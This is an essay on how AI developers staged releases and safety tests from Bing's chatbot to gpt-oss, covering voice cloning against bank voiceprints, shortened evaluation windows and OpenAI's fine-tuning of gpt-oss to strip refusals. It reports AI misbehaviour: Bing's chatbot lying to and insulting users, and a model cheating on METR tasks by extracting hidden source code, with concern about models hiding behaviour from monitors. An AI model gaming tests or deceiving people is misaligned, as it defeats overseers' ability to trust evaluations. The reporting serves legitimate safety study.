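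Users soon found the chatbot insulting them, lying and sulking. By 18 February both companies were trying to calm the public, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. Microsoft limited the chatbot's replies, and Business Today reported that it took months of work before users could again have long conversations without such outbursts.

Accounts differ on how much of OpenAI's safety training the Bing version had received. Either way, Microsoft used its early access to offer the model to the public while OpenAI was still working on the safeguards. Bing's chatbot had a waiting list, so this was not quite a general release, but the people Microsoft admitted could use GPT-4 35 days before OpenAI released it. Thousands of users held long, odd conversations that no tester had planned, which produced evidence missing from the private testing.

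An early warning appeared on a Microsoft support page on 23 November 2022, when a post complained of rude replies from a chatbot called "Sidney", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*. The post does not establish which model wrote the replies. Microsoft had reportedly been testing the chatbot in India and Indonesia, and a spokesperson later seemed to confirm the earlier testing, according to Futurism. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned from users there.

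Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up processes in 2021 for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models above certain levels of ability before their first release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. However, former OpenAI staff have said that Microsoft tried a version of GPT-4 on users in India before the board had fully reviewed it. If so, Microsoft did not need the board's approval before exposing people to the model.

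OpenAI's handling of safety later came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change from a charity to a business. Piedmont Exedra reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was one of three witnesses whose testimony suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

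### Claude, the model Anthropic held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had about 50 employees at the time. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, chose to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it. He wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a 2026 podcast interview, he gave a second reason, that Anthropic might not have had enough time to build the system safely.

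OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months after Anthropic decided to withhold Claude, and the race among AI developers began anyway. Withholding Claude therefore delayed the race by three months at most, assuming the unreleased model had no effect on competitors. Some industry observers have guessed that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT's release because its staff had heard about Claude, but there is no firm evidence for this. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

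Anthropic published safety research while it held back its own model. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI cites two Anthropic papers from late 2022. The first is about red teaming language models to reduce harmful answers. The second describes using models to write tests of other models' behaviour, and OpenAI cites it for the finding that larger models may be more prone to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In December 2022 Anthropic also described training a model with feedback from another model that follows written principles, a method similar to OpenAI's rule-based grading.

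A competitor could benefit from using this research before releasing its own model. The research probably did not require keeping Claude private, since Anthropic could have published the same papers alongside a product. The best argument that keeping Claude private helped is that a company of 50 people with millions of customers would have had less time for research.

Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling it "very commercially expensive". But many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money, a reputation that lasted as the company grew. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

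Critics could reasonably say that Anthropic's restraint did not last, since in March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then publicly available. Amodei compared his position in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. In that situation, one company's restraint does little unless the others have a reason to match it, and OpenAI had no such reason in 2022.

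### What people outside could prepare

Most schools, banks, social networks and governments could not prepare for GPT-4 because they did not know it existed. But ChatGPT launched 104 days before GPT-4, which gave them time to get used to a weaker OpenAI model. Schools could rewrite assignments and rules on cheating, though the detector for AI-written text that OpenAI offered them in January 2023 was too inaccurate to rely on.

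Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the release of ChatGPT on similar grounds. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* he calls it a great public service, in contrast to building the technology behind closed doors. Perrigo's account partly supports him, because it credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, after both models were out. The secret testing of GPT-4 had no comparable effect on governments. But ChatGPT also started the commercial rush that made long delays more expensive.

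Some of OpenAI's private findings would have been useful to particular outsiders. Chemical suppliers could have reviewed their address checks. Export officials might have wanted to know that GPT-4 could name companies more likely to break American export rules. OpenAI also warned that if many banks used GPT-4 to assess economic risks, they might all make the same mistake at once. A bank regulator could look into that danger before banks adopt the model. OpenAI could have briefed these people confidentially, as it did its testers, but its account of the interval mentions no such briefings. Its public appeal for work on AI literacy, economic resilience and early planning by governments came in the system card, when GPT-4 was already on sale.

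## LLaMA, voice cloning and video, 2023–2025: leaks and long previews

On 24 February 2023, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 in secret, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta considered applications case by case. Approved researchers could download the model and run it on their own machines.

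On 3 March someone posted the files on 4chan. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, this was a week after Meta began taking requests, and download instructions soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. The effective delay was seven days, shorter than Stable Diffusion's 12. Meta later got GitHub to remove a set of download links, but this didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

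### What people did with LLaMA

Programmers and researchers quickly built on LLaMA. Within days of the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions for less than $600. They took down their public demonstration about a week later because it was expensive to run and its filters were weak.

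Little of this research depended on the leak, because Stanford's researchers were the kind of applicants Meta wanted and Gerganov's program works with any copy of the weights. The leak mainly let hobbyists join in. Alpaca showed how cheap this kind of fine-tuning had become for a small team.

There is much less evidence of misuse. In June 2023 the Washington Post described sexually explicit chatbots built on LLaMA. The same month, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta about the model's potential use in spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They thought the company's vetting had been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at a military academy, had adapted an early LLaMA model for military intelligence work. A state institute could have obtained the model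 in several ways, so the leak may have made no difference.

This short list is weak evidence that LLaMA did little harm, because Meta could not see what people did with their copies. Meta did not conclude that it needed tighter controls, and in July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine takes a 15-second recording of a person's voice and some text, and produces speech that sounds like that person reading the text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts. It needs no fine-tuning for each new speaker. To generate speech, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result matches how the speaker would probably say the words.

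OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it in products months before announcing that it could clone voices. The model began voicing ChatGPT's replies in September 2023, and in November developers gained access to it with six preset voices recorded by actors. OpenAI withheld only the ability to clone a voice from a recording supplied by the user. It demonstrated this feature to policymakers from the summer of 2023, gave it to a few partners late that year and announced it publicly on 29 March 2024. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had scaled back its release plans after hearing from policymakers, educators and others.

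OpenAI required its partners to get the speaker's consent, tell listeners that the voice was synthetic and prevent individual users from cloning voices themselves. It also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. In one pilot, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video made for a school project. This was possible because the system needed only a short sample, which could also make it useful to fraudsters.

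OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes several such uses but gives no figures on attempted misuse or on how well the watermark survives copying. It also sets two conditions for any broad release of voice cloning. The service must check that the original speaker has knowingly agreed, and it must keep a list of prominent people whose voices it refuses to copy.

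By then the restriction kept voice cloning from almost nobody, because ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech startup, had opened its cloning service to the public in January 2023. The delay was effective for a few months at most if it began when OpenAI developed Voice Engine, and never effective if it began with the preview. The preview could still be useful as a warning, and OpenAI presented it partly as one. It asked for banks to stop accepting voice as proof of identity, and for policies to protect people's voices, public education, and better ways of tracing where audio and video come from.

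### Did banks stop trusting voices?

Many banks let customers verify their identity by phone with a voiceprint, a stored description of their voice that software compares with the caller's. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got past this check at Lloyds Bank. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, he uploaded five minutes of his own speech to ElevenLabs' free service and made some adjustments to the result. A Guardian journalist got past the voice check at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, in much the same way. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that 3.8 million people used voiceprints there, and another 7.1 million at the tax office.

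Banks therefore had good reason to act a year before OpenAI's appeal. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* reported that the chairman of the US Senate banking committee questioned six large banks about voice authentication in May 2023. In IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023), Lloyds defended its system as optional, one of several layers of security, and safer than asking customers for information they know.

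The March 2024 appeal did not reverse the trend. Two months later, Bank of Ireland announced that it would invest more than €34 million in its telephone and customer systems, including new voice authentication (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). On 22 July 2025, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some institutions still accepted voiceprints, which he said AI had "fully defeated" (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of AI voice fraud crisis in banking*, 2025).

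Institutions were still introducing and using voiceprint checks in 2026. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* told members of the small American lender that the service would start at the beginning of the year. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice to business customers, said voiceprint login for call centres would become available on 15 September, with one-time passcodes as an optional extra. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) shows that the Australian tax office was still using its system in January. Lloyds, whose check Cox had beaten, was still asking callers to say "My voice is my password", and its *Voice ID* page assures customers that only they can get into their accounts this way.

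The banks' best defence is that a voice alone rarely gives access to an account. KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* quotes Wells Fargo as saying it always pairs the voiceprint with another check. Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026) says the brokerage's system also examines the caller's device, network and background noise, and can recognise a synthetic voice, but it gives no error rate. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) reports that many detectors do well in the laboratory but worse on real telephone lines, where noise and compression distort the sound. Schwab is describing its own system, and Goldstein and Sattar work for a company that sells fraud detection, so neither source is disinterested.

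The risk from a cloned voice depends largely on whether the bank adds the voiceprint to its other checks or uses it to replace one. Suppose a thief's clone passes the voice check 60 per cent of the time, and the thief can answer the bank's security question 20 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the thief succeeds 12 per cent of the time when the bank requires both, but 60 per cent when the voice check replaces the question. The credit union advertised its voice service as replacing questions and passwords, and Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* says that the voiceprint reduces the need for extra questions.

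Some banks responded to the threat by adding checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* found that a third of 125 banking and payments executives surveyed in spring 2025 had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes. Another 47 per cent were preparing, and 20 per cent had no formal plan. But even some officials who settle disputes still thought voices were hard to copy. In early 2026 the British Financial Ombudsman Service rejected a complaint about voice checks at the bank first direct, partly reasoning that a voice can't be guessed or imitated the way a password can. The complaint was about regional accents, so nobody had argued about cloning.

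The losses are hard to measure. Goldstein and Sattar say that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30 per cent in 2025. Qasim, in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, cites the FBI's count of 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Those losses are under 5 per cent of all reported cybercrime losses, though victims often don't realise a criminal used AI. The FBI first counted such cases separately in 2025, so there is no trend yet, and the total covers every kind of AI fraud, not just voice cloning.

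Ending the use of voiceprints would also not stop frauds that deceive people. In the best-known case, criminals impersonated a company's finance chief and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million. No voiceprint system was involved. The employee needed a rule requiring a second confirmation through a known number, which works no matter how good the imitation is.

OpenAI's other three requests had mixed results. Tennessee's governor signed a law protecting people's voices from unauthorised copying, but did so eight days before the appeal. In *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, Jakimenko (2026) criticises the European Union's AI Act for leaving out identity verification. Banks and the FBI now publish advice on deepfakes, though it is unclear how many people follow it. In August 2026, Goldstein and Sattar still described audio watermarks as something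 to explore. They report more progress with systems that verify who is calling before anyone answers, so that nobody has to judge a voice. These systems have reached nearly all telephone subscribers in the United Kingdom.

### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to skip the state's primary. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs in under 20 minutes, for a fee of $150. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him.

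The US Federal Communications Commission ruled on 8 February that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and some exempt cases. The ruling took effect immediately and made it easier for state attorneys general to sue.

Several lawyers saw the robocall as the trigger for the FCC's action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) attributes the chairwoman's proposal to the robocall and to comments from 26 state attorneys general. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) notes that the ruling came just a week after she announced the proposal, and soon after the FCC had ordered a company to stop carrying the calls.

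But the FCC had opened its inquiry before the robocall, on 16 November 2023, according to its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). In that inquiry, the commission wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the existing law. The attorneys general sent their comments on 16 January, days before the robocall, and nobody who commented opposed the conclusion. The incident probably sped up a decision that the FCC was already likely to make. A commissioner's statement on the ruling discusses the Biden call at length, along with fake kidnappings and scams that imitate grandchildren.

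The public preview of Voice Engine cannot have influenced the ruling, because it came 50 days later. OpenAI's private demonstrations to policymakers began before the ruling and may have made some officials more receptive, but the ruling shows no sign of this. It does not mention OpenAI, and the evidence it cites is news reports of actual fraud involving a cheap product already on the market.

The ruling had little effect on the case that had hastened it. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different rule, for disguising the number the calls came from, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The commission also proposed further rules on AI-generated calls in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (September 2024).

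### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model takes in and produces sound directly, so it can reply almost as fast as a person and vary its tone. OpenAI released the text version immediately and promised a small trial of the voice mode in late June, which it then delayed by a month. The trial began on 30 July, 78 days after the announcement, and most paying users had access by late September.

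OpenAI said it postponed the release partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing some content, and partly to improve the product and prepare its servers for millions of users. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model from March to late June, so most of their work came before the extra month.

Because GPT-4o can produce any sound, it can also imitate its user. In one test, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices and added a classifier that checks the output as the model speaks. The system ends the conversation if the voice differs from the chosen preset.

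According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the classifier caught every significant departure in its tests, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct in English and 95 per cent in other languages. As with the GPT-2 detector, the share of false alarms would rise in ordinary use if departures were rarer there than in the tests. OpenAI did not say how many recordings it used, and a perfect score on a small set would be much less reassuring than on a large one.

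OpenAI put this safeguard in place before the public could use the voice mode, and it was more effective than anything the company had offered with GPT-2. However, it protects people only from imitation by OpenAI's own product. Preset voices can also cause trouble, and in May OpenAI withdrew one called Sky after listeners compared it to the actress Scarlett Johansson, who said she had declined to lend the company her voice.

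### Sora's ten-month preview

Sora generates video from a written description. OpenAI showed Sora's first clips on 15 February 2024, some a minute long, and gave access to red teamers and a group of artists and film-makers. It released a faster version to paying customers in many countries on 9 December, 298 days later.

In June, while Sora was still unreleased, the American start-up Luma opened its Dream Machine to the public, and the Chinese company Kuaishou and the American firm Runway introduced rival generators. Their clips were shorter than Sora's best demonstrations, but a few seconds are enough for a fake news report. For that kind of misuse, the effective delay was about four months.

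According to OpenAI's system card for Sora, red teamers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generated videos between September and December. This work began after the effective delay had ended, but OpenAI still used the results to adjust Sora's filters. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said in October that the company still had to improve the model, deal with impersonation and find enough computing power. On launch day, demand was so high that OpenAI had to stop accepting new accounts.

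The released version put a visible watermark on videos by default and attached a record of their origin in C2PA format, the industry standard published in 2022. OpenAI also kept an internal tool for checking whether a video had come from Sora, blocked sexual deepfakes, and at first let only a limited group of users upload images or footage of real people.

On 26 November, during the preview, some of the roughly 300 artists with early access to Sora put up a page on the Hugging Face website that let anyone generate videos through their accounts. They complained that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that it had to approve any video they wanted to share. OpenAI closed the early-access programme about three hours later. This cut off access because Sora ran on OpenAI's servers and the protesters had not leaked the model itself, whereas Meta could not withdraw LLaMA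 once its weights had leaked.

### What Sora 2 did to the safeguards

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with an invitation-only app for sharing videos. It now built the product around real people's faces. Users who recorded themselves and passed an identity check could let others put them in videos, and could later withdraw permission. OpenAI blocked depictions of living public figures who had not agreed, but allowed historical figures.

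The consent rule could not protect people who had died, and users soon made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, OpenAI stopped depictions of him at his estate's request. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it had fooled the identity check within 24 hours of the launch.

Sora's labels were no more effective. Within a week, the news site 404 Media had found several websites that removed Sora's watermark. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was not real, in a note that was easy to miss. A longer delay would not have enabled OpenAI to make the other platforms show its labels. In the same month, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16.

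OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app shut down in April, and the company scheduled the developer service to end in September. Press reports said OpenAI made the decision mainly because the model was expensive to run and the company wanted to concentrate on coding and business products.

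## Shorter tests and a postponed open model, 2024–2025

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week that spring.

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for detecting model abilities that could cause many deaths or enormous damage. According to three people familiar with the matter, company leaders had set a launch date in May, and some safety staff felt pressure to meet it. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the new model.

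A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Beforehand, the team had rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. This fallback was sensible because it meant a bad result would not force OpenAI to choose between cancelling the launch and ignoring the tests. But there was little time to question a good result, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal board that reviews such results, that it would have to work quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out 87 days after the launch.

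Testers did most of their work on earlier versions of both models, so testing time fell by less than the difference between six months and a week. Outside red teamers had started testing GPT-4o in March.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing had generally become shorter. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The newspaper's sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes one tester as saying the work had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

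OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models for misuse, such as helping to make a virus more transmissible, and to measure how dangerous they became. According to the report, it had apparently done so only with older, weaker models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping this promise. Another former employee objected to testing an unfinished version and releasing a different one. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

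### How long outside testers had

METR, which tests AI models' ability to act on their own, had early access to o3. It said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have led to better performance (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the test periods that developers and testers have made public, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the entries by hand. These are some of them:

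| Model | Released | Outside tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
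| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from 2024 to August 2025, and the shortest periods after that involve other testers, so the figures don't show a steady fall in testing time. The list also may not be typical, because many developers never disclose how long outside testers had.

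All of these periods were short by the European Union's standard. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release, but it had to deliver preliminary results after about three weeks.

### Which tests take time

Automation can greatly shorten some tests. With enough computers, a company can put a thousand written questions to a model as quickly as ten, and it can write the questions before the model exists. It can't prepare tests in advance in the same way if they depend on how the new model behaves. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment because a formal assessment would have required new experiments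 that take a long time to develop. Fine-tuning for misuse is also slow. Someone has to collect specialised data, train the model, measure it, and start again if the first attempt was poor.

A test that worked on earlier models can also fail on a new one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model completes it in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year. METR trusted none of these numbers. It still judged that the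 model could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on the general trend and on other test scores from OpenAI.

Another week with the same tasks would probably not have settled the matter, since METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on. METR also raised the question of whether training has taught a model to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitors. No ordinary pre-release test can check this, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

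Short tests are easier to defend when the new model is only a small step from one that people have already examined well. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR checked that the model was in line with the trend since GPT-5, then projected the trend forward to see whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months. Its high estimate for April 2026 was a time horizon of about 13 hours, which it considered too low for a catastrophe of the kinds it studies. But the argument relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that nothing in training had pushed the model to disguise its reasoning. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two longer risk assessment exercises that METR ran in 2026, one in February and March and one from August to October.

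### The open model that OpenAI postponed twice

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2, but postponed the release from June to July. On 11 July, about a week or less before the planned launch, Sam Altman postponed it again without setting a new date. He said that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to a news report reproduced in *OpenAI CEO* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes, so the second postponement lasted about three weeks.

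Altman's reason for the delay was that nobody can take back published weights. Aidan Clark, who headed the research, said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn from service (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). OpenAI can't see misuse of an open model, close an account or repair a filter, as it could with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

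Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. That figure is of limited use if an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away. Before release, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is after a capable attacker has altered it.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all of whom worked for OpenAI, tried to estimate these risks by acting as the attacker. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model.

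They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done to make GPT-4 safer, but rewarded the model for complying. It then refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on general tests.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it sets of specialist questions, some public and some internal. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

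For computer attacks, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had standard hacking tools and a browser, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions to the challenges.

They compared the altered models with o3, which OpenAI had judged below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. To see what gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download, they also compared it with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

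### What they found

The altered model did well on written questions about biology and worse on the practical problems of a laboratory:

| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Altered gpt-oss against the experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
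| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the questions that required long answers because it refused to answer any of them. The altered version beat the experts on the same test, so refusal rates alone would have made gpt-oss look misleadingly harmless.

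SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, supplied four more tests. The altered model's average score on these was about the same as o3's and three to five points higher than that of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

OpenAI cut several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's training data by about half, which is harder for an attacker to reverse than a trained refusal. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model that OpenAI had trained without the cut. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to build lasting safeguards into open models.

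Training the model for computer attacks achieved very little. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack unaided in any of the five simulated computer networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. The altered model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4 per cent. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

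Attackers can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a bank's network.

OpenAI concluded that even a skilled attacker could not raise gpt-oss to the High level, because the altered model remained below o3 overall and o3 was below High. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add only slightly to the dangers of existing open models. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

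The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. METR (2025) notes that o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Whether o3 counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on one test. However, o3 also scored below the experts on the new test with unpublished procedures, which gives some support to OpenAI's judgment.

### What outside reviewers changed

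OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them a draft of the study, details of the training data, records from an altered o4-mini and an hour to question the researchers. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones. METR made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9 of those, though METR considered one only partly adopted.

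Some of the changes affected the results. OpenAI added the training data on laboratory errors, created the test with unpublished procedures, and reran ProtocolQA after correcting a version that had overstated the models' performance. OpenAI rejected an urgent recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. The reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI said no other test measured the same thing. It also declined to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

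METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about where the High level begins. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI first replied that it makes a broad judgment from many kinds of evidence. OpenAI later said it had set thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not show them to METR. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not the standard OpenAI compared them with.

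### Did OpenAI mark its own work?

OpenAI chose the attacks, ran most of the tests, set the threshold and decided what the results meant. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about the review. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

OpenAI's reason, given in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), is that few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skill to repeat such an experiment, so outsiders could contribute more by reviewing it. That is plausible for a training run costing a million dollars or more. The reviewers found real faults, and the machine-learning conference ICLR later accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for 2026. Since August 2025, anyone with enough money has been able to repeat the attack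 on the published weights, but if someone finds that OpenAI underestimated the danger, it is too late to do anything about the release.

### Why it waited

OpenAI may also have wanted a better product. In June, Altman said of the first postponement that the researchers had done something unexpected and worth waiting for. Clark said of the second that the company wanted to be proud of the model in every respect, which covers more than safety. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, saw the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models.

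Competition would normally be a reason to release sooner. It explains the delay only if OpenAI feared that its model would compare badly with rivals, and no public evidence settles whether it did. At least some of the safety testing in those weeks appears to have been real. Alibaba published Qwen 3 Thinking on 25 July, and OpenAI tested it and added it to the study before releasing gpt-oss 11 days later.

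### How rival models changed the answer

Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day Altman announced the second postponement. When SecureBio made its assessment, DeepSeek's model was the strongest open model available for comparison, and the altered gpt-oss generally outperformed it. OpenAI then tested the two newer open models and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. By the time of the release, OpenAI could report that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do.

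The postponement made the release of gpt-oss look safer partly because other companies had published their models in the meantime. The danger from gpt-oss was the same, and OpenAI reported no new outside defence. For biology, the effective delay was two weeks at most, and arguably zero if Kimi K2 counts as roughly equal to gpt-oss.

In OpenAI's comparison, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the rivals' worst-case abilities were probably greater than their scores. That strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little, though it does not make the total danger any smaller.

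Comparing each model only with the last one released has the same weakness as it had with GPT-2, because small increases in danger add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended also judging a model's absolute danger, which was the purpose of the comparison with o3. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They asked for ways to stop people fine-tuning models for certain tasks, and for more investment in defences against biological and computer attacks.

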